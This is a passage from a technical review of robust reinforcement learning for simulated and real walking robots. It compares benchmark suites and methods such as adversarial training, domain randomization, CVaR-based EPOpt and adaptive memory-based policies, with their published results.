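| MSK-Bench | 22 with a muscle-driven body | Action and observation noise, muscle strength | The task's own noise | Area under the success curve | Several, but no error bars |

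Scores from different suites are not interchangeable. The older Real-World RL suite also differs from the others in that its published results mostly measure learning with faults present from the start of training.

### Tuning to the suite

Once a suite is public, developers can improve their scores on it without making their robots more robust in general. The RRLS comparison somewhat favors M2TD3, because the parameter ranges come from experiments by M2TD3's creators. Its lead might shrink on ranges that someone else chose, though this does not make the results wrong.

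RoboGauge is designed for use during development. Wu and colleagues use its scores to adjust training and select policies, and they report that their changes to the training commands and speed targets raised the peak score by 11%. They trained each method with three seeds and kept the policy with the highest RoboGauge score. The best of three is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the published scores are somewhat too high for all four methods, especially those with the most variable training. The trials on the real Go2 are better evidence, particularly the 30 cm obstacle, which is slightly higher than anything in the suite.

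A suite could limit this problem by keeping some perturbations secret or by drawing new ranges for each round of comparisons. Developers would then tune on the public part and report results on the rest. A simpler step is to take a policy tuned on one suite and test it on another. If it does well on both, its score is less likely to depend on the details of either.

### How widely researchers use them

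There is little sign so far that any suite has become the standard. The clearest case of reuse is RobustRLlib, which extends Robust-Gymnasium's interface for random disturbances, but the two projects share authors. Wibowo et al., an independent group, reanalyzed Robust-Gymnasium's published results but ran their new experiments in a small grid world. Gu et al. and Chen et al. both discuss RRLS as related work but built their own collections of tests. RoboGauge and MSK-Bench date from 2026, so other groups have had little time to adopt them.

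Many recent studies of walking robots still use custom tests. Yang and colleagues chose their own torso masses, Kordos and colleagues their own delay, and Li and colleagues their own pushes. A custom test can match the robot and the question more closely than a general suite. But nobody can tell whether a policy that handles three times the normal torso mass in one laboratory is more robust than one that handles a 20 ms delay in another.

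## Experiments in training against an adversary

An adversary can disturb a policy throughout training as well as in tests of the finished policy, so that the policy practices mainly on the disturbances it handles worst. This is a practical attempt at the max-min objective, and researchers have tried many versions of it since 2017, mostly on the standard MuJoCo robots. Withstanding the kind of disturbance used in training is a fairly easy test, so it matters whether each study also tested the policy on a different kind.

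### How RARL works

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) builds on the idea from control theory that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the foot moves as if something were pulling it backward. A policy that copes with every extra force up to a certain size should therefore cope with simulator errors that have a similar effect.

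Their method, RARL, trains a policy $\mu$ and an adversary $\nu$ in the same simulator. Both receive the robot's state at every step. The policy sets the motor command $a_t$, and the adversary applies a force $f_t$. The policy earns the ordinary reward $r$ and the adversary earns $-r$, so the game is zero-sum:

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, f_t)\Big]$$

The adversary can push only at certain points:

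| Body | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|
| Hopper | The foot |
| Walker2d | Both feet |
| HalfCheetah | The torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | The center of the body |
| Pendulum on a cart | The center of the pendulum |

RARL alternates between training the policy and training the adversary, starting with the policy. It uses TRPO for both and keeps one fixed while the other trains. The policy trains on episodes that include the adversary's forces. The maximum force sets the difficulty. When it is zero, RARL is the same as plain TRPO. An adversary that is too strong can prevent the policy from ever succeeding and make training unstable.

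### What RARL gained

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. These are the nominal returns of the best ones:

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

RARL's best policy was 7% to 8% ahead on two tasks and about level on the others. The mean over all 50 policies was higher with RARL on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. RARL policies also did better against a new adversary trained to attack the finished policy, but this adversary used the same kind of force as the training adversary.

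The sweeps of mass and friction are a harder test, because every policy had trained with fixed values (a torso mass of 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d and 6.36 for HalfCheetah). Pinto and colleagues found that RARL policies kept more of their return when either mass or friction changed. When both changed at once, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored higher for most combinations. The paper reports these results only in charts, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

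The friction sweep is closer to the training conditions than it first appears. On Hopper, the adversary learned to push horizontally while the robot was in the air and to counteract gravity while the foot was on the ground. Counteracting gravity reduces friction, so the policy had in effect trained on a slippery floor.

Two later studies reran RARL with less success. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, found almost no difference in nominal return between RARL and TRPO on Hopper and Walker2d, and a slightly lower one for RARL on HalfCheetah. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, trained five policies per method on the original force tasks. They then trained three new adversaries against each policy and recorded the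 lowest return. Each cell shows the nominal return followed by the return under attack:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no adversary | 11,300 / 10,200 | 3,480 / 500 | 4,180 / 3,740 |
| Domain randomization | 12,100 / 11,200 | 3,550 / 1,790 | 4,270 / 3,610 |
| RARL with TRPO | 6,800 / 3,300 | 290 / 260 | 320 / 140 |
| RARL with TD3 | 10,400 / 10,000 | 2,420 / 820 | 3,950 / 3,110 |
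| M2TD3 | 11,500 / 10,700 | 3,250 / 2,640 | 4,590 / 4,260 |

The TRPO version scored 290 on Hopper, so far below the original 3,590 that the result hardly tests RARL as published. TRPO often needs more simulated experience than TD3, and training lasted only two million steps. The TD3 version gives a fairer comparison. Of these three robots, training against the adversary helped only Hopper, and domain randomization helped Hopper more.

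### Why alternating training can diverge

RARL's alternating updates may explain some of these failures. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game between two numbers:

$$f(x,y) = y^2 - x^2 + c\,xy$$

The policy sets $x$ to make $f$ large and the adversary sets $y$ to make it small. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If the players take turns and each finds its exact best response, the policy plays $x = cy/2$ and the adversary replies with $y = -cx/2$. Each full round multiplies $y$ by $-c^2/4$, so the game diverges if $c$ is above 2. If $c = 3$ and $y$ starts at 1, $y$ becomes −2.25, then 5.06, and is above 3,000 after ten rounds.

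Small simultaneous steps avoid this divergence. When $c = 3$ and each player moves by 0.1 times its own slope, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 15% per step. RARL does not compute exact best responses, so it does not necessarily diverge, and shorter phases reduce the risk. But each player still has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing.

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found the same weakness in linear systems with quadratic costs, where alternating greedy updates easily destabilized the system. They proposed other update rules and studied their convergence in this setting. Linear systems are among the easiest control problems, so adversarial training may also be unstable for walking robots, whose dynamics change at every footfall.

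### Several adversaries at once

A single adversary can also settle on one style of attack and leave other weaknesses untested. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues proposed RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), which trains the policy against adversaries drawn at random from a group.

Dong and colleagues argued that averaging over the whole group of adversaries gives too little weight to the worst cases. Their method, ROLAH, measures the policy's return against every adversary in a "herd", updates only the $k$ most harmful, and then trains the policy on its average return against the worst $k$. With $k = 1$ this is pure worst-case training, and with $k$ equal to the size of the herd it resembles RAP. An intermediate $k$ is meant to keep one unrealistic attack from dominating training.

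All these adversaries applied forces, as in RARL. The table shows normalized returns over ten seeds, including a test with noise in the motor commands and one with a new adversary trained against each finished policy:

| Robot and test | TRPO | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, action noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
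| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, action noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, action noise | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

When attacked by a new adversary, ROLAH kept 88% of its undisturbed return on Hopper, and TRPO kept 54%. On HalfCheetah, ROLAH kept 60% and TRPO kept 21%. The Walker2d results are less certain because the error margins are as large as ±0.44.

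Dong and colleagues also changed mass and friction together, which none of the adversaries had done. ROLAH scored clearly higher than the other methods on Hopper and HalfCheetah and was competitive on Walker2d. Together with the action-noise results, these scores are better evidence than RARL's own results that training against forces can help with other disturbances.

The theoretical case for a small herd is weaker. Dong and colleagues prove that a large enough set of sufficiently different adversaries approximates the worst one to within an error $\epsilon$, and they conclude that about $1/\epsilon$ adversaries are needed. But the theorem gives only a minimum size for the set, so it does not establish that a small herd is enough. A second theorem covers adversaries drawn at random. If each has a 1% chance of being close enough to the worst, 299 draws give a 95% chance of including at least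 one that is. Both theorems concern fixed adversaries, but ROLAH's keep learning.

### A critic that knows the simulator's parameters

In M2TD3, the method by Tanabe and colleagues, the adversary normally chooses physical parameters $\omega$, such as friction and torso mass, and keeps them fixed for an episode. The critic receives these parameters along with the state and action. It can therefore estimate how a little more friction would change the return without another simulation. In simplified form, with a step size $\eta$, each update moves the policy's weights $\theta$ and the suspected worst parameters $\hat\omega$ in opposite directions:

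$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, Q(s, \pi_\theta(s), \hat\omega), \qquad \hat\omega \leftarrow \hat\omega - \eta\,\nabla_{\hat\omega}\, Q(s, \pi_\theta(s), \hat\omega)$$

The policy never receives $\omega$, so a real robot would not have to measure its floor's friction. M2TD3 tracks five candidates for the worst parameters and updates only the one that currently looks worst. It replaces a candidate that gets too close to another or is rarely the worst. On a pendulum task, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

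The main comparison covered 19 tasks with one to three varying parameters. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 of them. Tanabe and colleagues also adapted RARL so that its adversary chose parameters instead of forces, and trained it with DDPG. A DDPG version of M2TD3 beat this RARL on all 19 tasks, so M2TD3's advantage over RARL does not come only from its better base algorithm.

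A method that truly maximized the worst case would never do worse than domain randomization on that score. M2TD3 did when the range was narrow. These are worst-case returns with friction as the only changing parameter:

| Robot and friction range | TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.1–3.0 | 30 | 6,760 | 5,270 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1–4.0 | −340 | 3,190 | 3,140 |
| Hopper, 0.1–2.0 | 2,840 | 3,420 | 2,880 |
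| Hopper, 0.1–3.0 | 400 | 528 | 621 |

Tanabe and colleagues suggest that max-min training found suboptimal policies. On Hopper's narrow friction range, it scored barely higher than TD3, which was trained at a single friction value. The choice of range mattered far more than the training method. Extending the range from 2.0 to 3.0 cut all three scores by 78% to 86%, to less than a robot would earn by standing still for a whole episode.

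The study also compared M2TD3's DDPG version, which assumes that the parameters stay fixed during an episode, with M3DDPG, which assumes that the adversary can change them at every step. M3DDPG was originally designed for teams of agents. M2TD3's DDPG version beat it on 17 of the 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah with varying friction, the worst-case return was 2,240 for M2TD3's DDPG version and −130 for M3DDPG. This fits the theory that guarding against constantly changing parameters is too pessimistic if the real parameters stay the same throughout an episode.

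### A sequence of fixed worst cases

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* avoids the two-player game. Its method, IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), solves a series of ordinary training problems:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomization.
2. Search the parameter range for the simulator in which the current controller does worst.
3. Train a new SAC policy in that simulator alone.
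4. Add the new policy and its critic to a collection, then return to step 2.

The published experiments used three or four such policies. At each step of a test episode, each policy's critic estimates the return that policy would get, and the controller uses the policy with the lowest estimate. The controller therefore acts as if it were in the worst simulator it has trained in. Each policy also has a network that predicts the next state. If the latest prediction was poor, the controller ignores that policy, and if no policy remains, it uses the default one.

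The next table gives worst-case returns from both papers for the 11 tasks they share. Here, RARL is the adapted version whose adversary chooses parameters:

| Task and number of varying parameters | RARL | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | SAC | IWOCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | −1,770 | 1,640 | 4,130 | −1,000 | 900 |
| Ant, 3 | −2,380 | −320 | 100 | −2,100 | −520 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | −700 | 2,120 | 2,610 | −200 | 1,810 |
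| HalfCheetah, 3 | −810 | 1,090 | 930 | −260 | 250 |
| Hopper, 2 | 334 | 468 | 533 | 1,400 | 3,268 |
| Hopper, 3 | 164 | 210 | 284 | 580 | 1,266 |
| HumanoidStandup, 2 | 57,800 | 73,100 | 65,000 | 38,000 | 64,100 |
| HumanoidStandup, 3 | 55,400 | 54,100 | 62,000 | 36,000 | 68,600 |
| Pendulum, 2 | 2 | 57 | 356 | – | 1,000 |
| Walker, 2 | 60 | 2,310 | 3,140 | 800 | 3,800 |
| Walker, 3 | 0 | 1,320 | 1,940 | 500 | 3,890 |

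IWOCS had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 on 6 of the 11 tasks. On a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, IWOCS averaged 1.88. The two Hopper tasks account for most of that lead, and without them the average is 1.08.

Part of the Hopper result comes from SAC, which at least doubled M2TD3's score without any robust training. IWOCS then more than doubled SAC's score. It reached 3,268 on a task that includes friction up to 3.0 and changes in torso mass, so M2TD3's low Hopper scores were avoidable.

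IWOCS may also benefit from its prediction check, which provides information during the test about which simulator it is running in, while M2TD3's policy chooses actions from the current state alone. IWOCS took about twice as long to run as plain SAC with the same number of training steps, for example 45 hours instead of 24 on the three-parameter Walker task.

The IWOCS study copied its competitors' scores from the M2TD3 paper instead of rerunning the methods, which is risky because results can differ greatly between implementations. For example, M2TD3's worst-case return on the three-parameter Ant task was 100 in its original paper but 2,323 in Zouitine and colleagues' later RRLS comparison.

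The parameter tests in both papers varied the same parameters over the same range as in training, so the scores are not evidence of how the policies would handle a push or a faulty sensor.

### Disturbing actions and observations

An adversary can also interfere through the robot's own motor commands, so developers don't need to choose points for it to push or a range of masses. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions of this. In the first, the adversary replaces the policy's command with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In the second, called NR-MDP, it mixes its own command $\bar a$ into every action:

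$$u = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* trains a policy against an adversary that interferes with its actions in one of two ways. In the PR-MDP, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the policy's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$. In the NR-MDP, the robot receives a mixture of the two, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$. The paper compares the first to sudden pushes and the second to a steady force. Training this way might also help with other disturbances. For example, if the NR-MDP adversary always opposes the policy, so that $\bar a = -a$, the robot's motors receive $(1-2\alpha)a$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 80% of the intended command, which has much the same effect as making every part of the robot 25% heavier.

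The theory is more favorable for occasional replacement. Tessler and colleagues prove that, for problems small enough to solve exactly, alternating training converges to the optimal solution when one player finds its full best response and the other makes only a one-step improvement. Occasional replacement also never requires an optimal policy to act randomly, whereas mixed commands may, because the adversary can exploit a predictable action.

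In the MuJoCo experiments, both versions improved nominal performance as well as robustness to abrupt disturbances and changed mass. Training did not include changes in mass. NR-MDP's poor worst-case results in RRLS may be compatible with these improvements, because RRLS includes bodies that differ far more than a small change in motor commands can imitate.

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* found that policies were generally more robust to action disturbances than to disturbances in observations or dynamics. Training with action disturbances may therefore add protection against the type of disturbance that policies already handle best.

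In SA-DRL (State-Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning, 2020) and ATLA (Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries, 2021), Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced adversaries that alter observations. The policy acts on a false state, $a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t)$, but the adversary does not change the robot's true state. Tanabe and colleagues point out that these methods do not address errors in the simulated physics, and that their alternating updates could diverge, as RARL's can.

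Training on false observations can still help with some other faults, as the RobustRLlib comparison showed for action errors.

### Timid gaits and selective attacks on humanoids

A policy under constant attack can learn to move cautiously all the time. In their 2025 humanoid study, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy learns to recognize a persistent disturbance and responds with a defensive gait instead of fixing its weak points. They therefore made the adversary pay for each attack:

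$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r^{\text{adv}}_t\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is 1 if the adversary attacks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The reward $r^{\text{adv}}$ increases when the robot falls, tilts, rotates quickly or moves rapidly up or down. The adversary could alter the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, motor commands, joint torques, and the stiffness and damping of its joint controllers.

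The attack penalty $\lambda$ made the attacks selective. In one simulated episode, the adversary did not attack the Unitree G1 on flat ground, then made it fall with a few attacks as it reached a staircase. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the policies trained against the adversary, but raising it to 10 made them worse because the attacks became too rare.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against a persistent adversary at four attack strengths. When tested without disturbances, these policies lost performance faster as attack strength increased than policies trained with selective attacks did. Their performance fell below that of a policy trained with domain randomization, which confirms that constant attacks during training can make a policy worse in ordinary conditions.

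The simulated stress tests compared three training methods, all starting from the same kinds of task. These are the success rates:

| Test | Undisturbed training | Domain randomization | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Selective attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

Domain randomization used the same types and sizes of disturbance as the adversary but gave no protection against well-timed attacks. The 95.7% result is less impressive than it looks because that policy had trained against this type of attack. Under random disturbances, the two robust methods differed by only 3 percentage points.

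The trials on a real G1 are a better test of other conditions. Each policy made 20 attempts on each surface:

| Surface | Domain randomization | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The gains on slopes and stairs are unlikely to be due to chance, but those on the other three surfaces could be. The randomized policy often tripped over thin ridges between sections of the course, which barely showed up on the robot's terrain map. The other policy had trained with a corrupted map, so its success there doesn't show that it can handle an entirely new kind of fault. Gravel, sand and grass differ more from the attacks in training because they change how the robot's feet contact the ground.

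Zhang and colleagues tested a second skill, a 48-second dance. The robot lost its balance after 26 seconds with the randomized policy but completed the dance with the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training started from a pre-trained policy, so extra training could explain part of the gains if the randomized policies did not get the same amount.

### Work on disturbances in 2026

Training against an adversary can protect a controller from only some disturbances of the same type. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* found that protection can depend on the size of the attack, and Shi and colleagues found that it can depend on the direction of the push.

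Some recent humanoid work gives the policy an estimate of the disturbance instead of training it against the worst one. *ADAPT* (2026) uses a model of the robot's dynamics to calculate the unexplained forces and torques on its body, without force sensors, and passes them to the policy. On a Unitree G1, this improved robustness to torso disturbances, pushes while standing and uneven loads in the hands. It also improved velocity tracking under disturbances outside the training range. The baseline policy received only the robot's internal sensor readings, so the comparison does not show whether the estimate works better than adversarial training.

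*ReACT* (2026) trains a network to estimate the external force and torque and compares the robot's movements under matched loads. It lists adversarial training and varied dynamics as established ways to improve robustness, but warns that varying the dynamics too broadly can make a robot follow its commands less accurately.

The word "adversarial" in the title of *ADP* refers to a network that judges whether the robot's motion resembles reference data, not to one that disturbs the robot. The largest impulse at which at least 80% of trials succeeded was 16.7% higher with ADP than with AMP. That improvement is evidence for better reference motions, not for training against attacks.

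## Experiments in training on many simulators at once

Drawing many simulators at random takes less computation than training an adversary. The policy can then train on all of them, or only on those where it does badly.

### Keeping only the worst episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, chose the second option. Their method, EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization), starts from an *ensemble*, a probability distribution over simulators with different masses, frictions and other properties. It then repeats four steps:

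1. Draw 240 simulators from the ensemble.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each.
3. Keep the episodes with the lowest returns, for example the worst 10%.
4. Update the policy with TRPO on those episodes alone.

The quantity that EPOpt tries to raise is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean return over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. If $q_\epsilon$ is the return that separates this fraction from the rest,

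$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid R \le q_\epsilon\,]$$

Suppose a policy gets these returns in ten simulators: 3,600, 3,500, 3,500, 3,400, 3,400, 3,300, 3,200, 3,000, 1,200 and 800. The ordinary mean is 2,890. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the CVaR is the mean of the two lowest returns, 1,000. Raising the best return from 3,600 to 4,000 would leave the CVaR unchanged, while raising the worst from 800 to 1,200 would increase it to 1,200. With $\epsilon = 1$, the CVaR equals the ordinary mean, which domain randomization maximizes. With a very small $\epsilon$, it approaches the worst-case return.

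This selection is wasteful, because with $\epsilon = 0.1$ each update uses only 24 of the 240 episodes. EPOpt also runs only one episode per simulator, so some of those 24 may have been selected because of an unlucky start in an easy simulator. Training with a small $\epsilon$ from the beginning was unstable, probably because the policy rarely learned from good episodes. When comparing values of $\epsilon$, the researchers therefore used $\epsilon = 1$ for the first 100 updates and the smaller value being tested for the next 100.

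### What EPOpt gained on Hopper

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained plain TRPO policies on Hoppers with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9. Each policy became unstable when the mass differed even slightly from the one it was trained on. An EPOpt policy trained on a range of masses centered on 6 did well at almost every mass they tested.

They then varied four properties at once: torso mass (3 to 9), ground friction (1.5 to 2.5), joint damping (1 to 4) and joint inertia (0.5 to 1.5). The table shows how returns varied over a grid of simulators. The "single simulator" policy trained only at the average values:

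| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

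Training on many simulators accounted for most of the improvement in the mean. Concentrating on the worst 10% then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. A return of about 2,500 corresponds roughly to a Hopper that moves forward for the whole episode without falling. The single-simulator policy fell short of that return in more than half of the tests, the policy trained on the average in more than a quarter, and the one with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in 5% to 10%. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.05 hardly raised the 5th percentile and lowered everything else.

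The EPOpt policy for HalfCheetah also did well throughout the ensemble, but the evidence is a chart of returns at different masses and frictions, with no table like the one for Hopper.

These tests covered conditions like those in training. In a harder test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed Hopper's torso mass at 6 during training and varied only friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy still coped with a broad range of torso masses, though not as broad as when training had also varied the mass. Varying the other three properties may have put the robot in many of the postures that a heavier or lighter torso would cause.

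### Fitting the ensemble to one robot

If the ensemble is far from the real robot, practice on its worst members may be of little use. EPOpt can shift the ensemble using data from the *target*, the system on which the policy will finally run. It gives each candidate set of parameters $p_i$ a weight:

$$w_i \;\propto\; \frac{P_{\text{prior}}(p_i)}{P_{\text{sampling}}(p_i)} \prod_{t} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, p_i)$$

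The product measures how well simulator $i$ predicts each step of an episode recorded on the target. The fraction in front accounts for the designer's prior belief about the parameters and corrects for how the program chose its candidates.

Small differences in prediction between candidate simulators compound quickly. If one assigns each observed step a probability 1% lower than another does, its weight after 1,000 steps is smaller by a factor of about 23,000. In a Hopper test with an unusual mass and friction, five target episodes were enough for a return above 2,500, and 11 for a good policy. Plain TRPO trained from scratch on the target would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to do as well.

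The target in this test was another simulated Hopper, so some combination of mass and friction matched it exactly. On a real robot, all the candidates may be wrong, and the same calculation will then favor the least wrong one with unjustified confidence. Dai and colleagues' experiment illustrates the danger, although it used a different fitting method: its friction estimate was more than three times the true value. The search also requires much more computation as the number of unknown parameters grows.

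### When the average hides the failures

Domain randomization and CVaR training produce the same policy if one gait is best in every simulator. The policies differ when avoiding rare falls makes the robot slower the rest of the time.

Suppose policy A gets a return of 3,500 in 95% of simulators but falls in the other 5% and gets 1,000. Policy B is slower and gets 3,300 in every simulator. A has the higher average, 3,375, so domain randomization favors it. Over the worst 10% of simulators, A averages 2,250, so CVaR training with $\epsilon = 0.1$ favors B. Domain randomization would favor B only if A fell in more than 8% of simulators.

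Random draws can also miss harmful sequences of disturbances, as Shi and colleagues' adversary showed.

CVaR training can slow learning, because good episodes contain information too. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compared several versions of PPO on a four-legged robot, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and ten training runs each. Two methods that target CVaR directly tended to learn less from successes because they give high-return episodes less weight. The comparison measured returns in the training environment, so it shows slower learning rather than a difference in robustness. This slower learning may help explain why EPOpt made training on Hopper less reliable in Packer and colleagues' experiments.

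### Why wide ranges make gaits cautious

A designer who is unsure about the real robot may widen the training ranges, but this has a drawback, as friction shows. For a hip height of 0.65 m, the farthest a foot can land ahead of the hip without slipping is 26 cm on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, but only 3 cm on a floor with a coefficient of 0.05. A policy that cannot tell the two floors apart has to take tiny steps on both or fall on the slippery one.

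In Dai and colleagues' study, the policy that walked on its knees had trained with heavy loads and friction coefficients as low as 0.05.

Cha and colleagues measured the cost more gradually on their simulated humanoid TOCABI. They trained policies on three sets of ranges and tested them in a different simulator with normal parameter values. These are the errors in forward speed:

| Training range | Masses and friction, relative to normal | Speed error |
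|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8–1.2 | 0.35 m/s |
| Medium | 0.6–1.4 | 0.20 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4–1.6 | 0.27 m/s |

The narrow range did worst even though the robot had its normal mass, probably because the policy still had to cope with a different simulator. The three sets also differed in delay, motor strength and joint properties, so the table doesn't show which of these mattered.

Training on a range that includes the test conditions does not guarantee success either. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared several widths of domain randomization. Near the normal settings, a narrow range often improved on no randomization, but widening it could reduce the gain. In simulators whose settings were further from normal, the two widest ranges overlapped with the test conditions but did not consistently beat the narrower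 ones. The best width depended on both the algorithm and the task. SAC, for example, gained substantially from randomization on tasks where a two-legged robot stands or walks.

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* reports that policies for the four-legged Laikago worked on the real robot after training without randomized dynamics, although earlier work with the same robot had relied on randomization or on adapting the policy to the hardware. Other design choices can therefore make a policy robust enough for an ordinary transfer from simulator to robot, at least on a stable four-legged machine.

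### Policies that work out the conditions

A policy with memory can avoid some of this caution by comparing the movement it commanded with the movement that followed.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained such a policy in two stages. In the first, the policy learned to walk in simulation with 17 extra numbers that described the robot's load, motors, friction and the local ground height. A network compressed these into an eight-number summary. A real robot cannot measure the 17 numbers directly, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate the summary from the last half second of movements and commands.

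In this second stage, the robot walked using the network's own estimates, which were poor at first. The training data therefore included stumbles caused by wrong estimates as well as smooth walking.

The simulated tests used slightly wider ranges than training, such as loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6. The conditions also changed more often, about once per second instead of once every 2.5 seconds. Each figure covers three training runs with 1,000 episodes per run:

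| Policy | Success rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates all 17 numbers | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| RMA, estimates the summary | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Receives the true summary | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

RMA closed about 80% of the gap between the randomized policy and the policy with perfect information. Estimating all 17 numbers worked less well, perhaps because it requires unnecessary distinctions, such as between a heavy load and weak motors.

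Even the policy with perfect information failed in almost a quarter of the episodes, so inferring the conditions cannot prevent every fall. Some combinations of conditions may have been too difficult for the robot, or the policy may not have learned how to respond to them.

Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, tested memory and randomization separately on the two-legged Cassie. They trained ten policies of each kind. The randomized ones practiced with 61 physical parameters that changed at the start of every episode, including the position of the pelvis's center of mass. The table shows how long the robot walked on average, with each trial limited to 40 seconds:

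| Policy | Ten randomized simulators | Real Cassie |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, no randomization | 14.8 s | 12.3 s |
| No memory, randomization | 22.1 s | Not tested |
| Memory (LSTM), no randomization | 23.5 s | 11.7 s |
| Memory (LSTM), randomization | 40.0 s | 40.0 s |

Without randomization, LSTM policies earned higher returns in training than memoryless ones but did no better on the real robot, apparently because they had overfitted to the simulator. Memoryless policies trained with randomization moved so shakily that the researchers did not risk testing them on hardware. All ten policies with both memory and randomization walked for the full 40 seconds on the real Cassie.

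The researchers then trained another network to reconstruct the physical parameters from the LSTM's memory. For the front-to-back position of the pelvis's center of mass, the average error was 31% for policies trained with randomization and 62% for those trained without it. Most other parameters, which had varied less, showed no such difference. The policies seem to have learned one gait that tolerates small changes and a way to detect the large change in the center of mass. This fits the button example from the theory, since the center of mass stayed fixed throughout each episode.

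### Several solutions from one simulator

The opposite approach is to train in a single simulator but learn several ways of doing the task. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, introduced SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning), an extension of SAC. One network contains several policies, and a label $z$ determines which of them controls the robot. The reward is

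$$r^{\text{SMERL}}_t = r_t + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\,R \ge R^* - \epsilon\,]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s_t) - \log p(z)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a network that predicts the label from the robot's state, and $R^*$ is the best return of an ordinary SAC policy. A policy receives the bonus when its movements are easy to tell apart from the others', but only if its return is within $\epsilon$ of $R^*$. With five equally likely labels, a correct prediction made with full certainty adds $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ per step before multiplication by $\alpha$, and a prediction at chance level adds nothing.

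At test time, the robot tries each of the five policies for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. The experiments used versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d in which the robot has to reach a goal or hold a set speed. Kumar and colleagues added an obstacle, pushed on a joint for a few time steps or temporarily switched off some motors. SMERL was at least as robust as SAC in all nine combinations of robot and perturbation. SAC with five policies usually beat SAC with one, so part of SMERL's advantage over a single policy came from being able to choose the best of five. No method completed most tasks under the largest perturbations.

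Returns for HalfCheetah under increasing force show why the choice helps. These are negative, and closer to zero is better:

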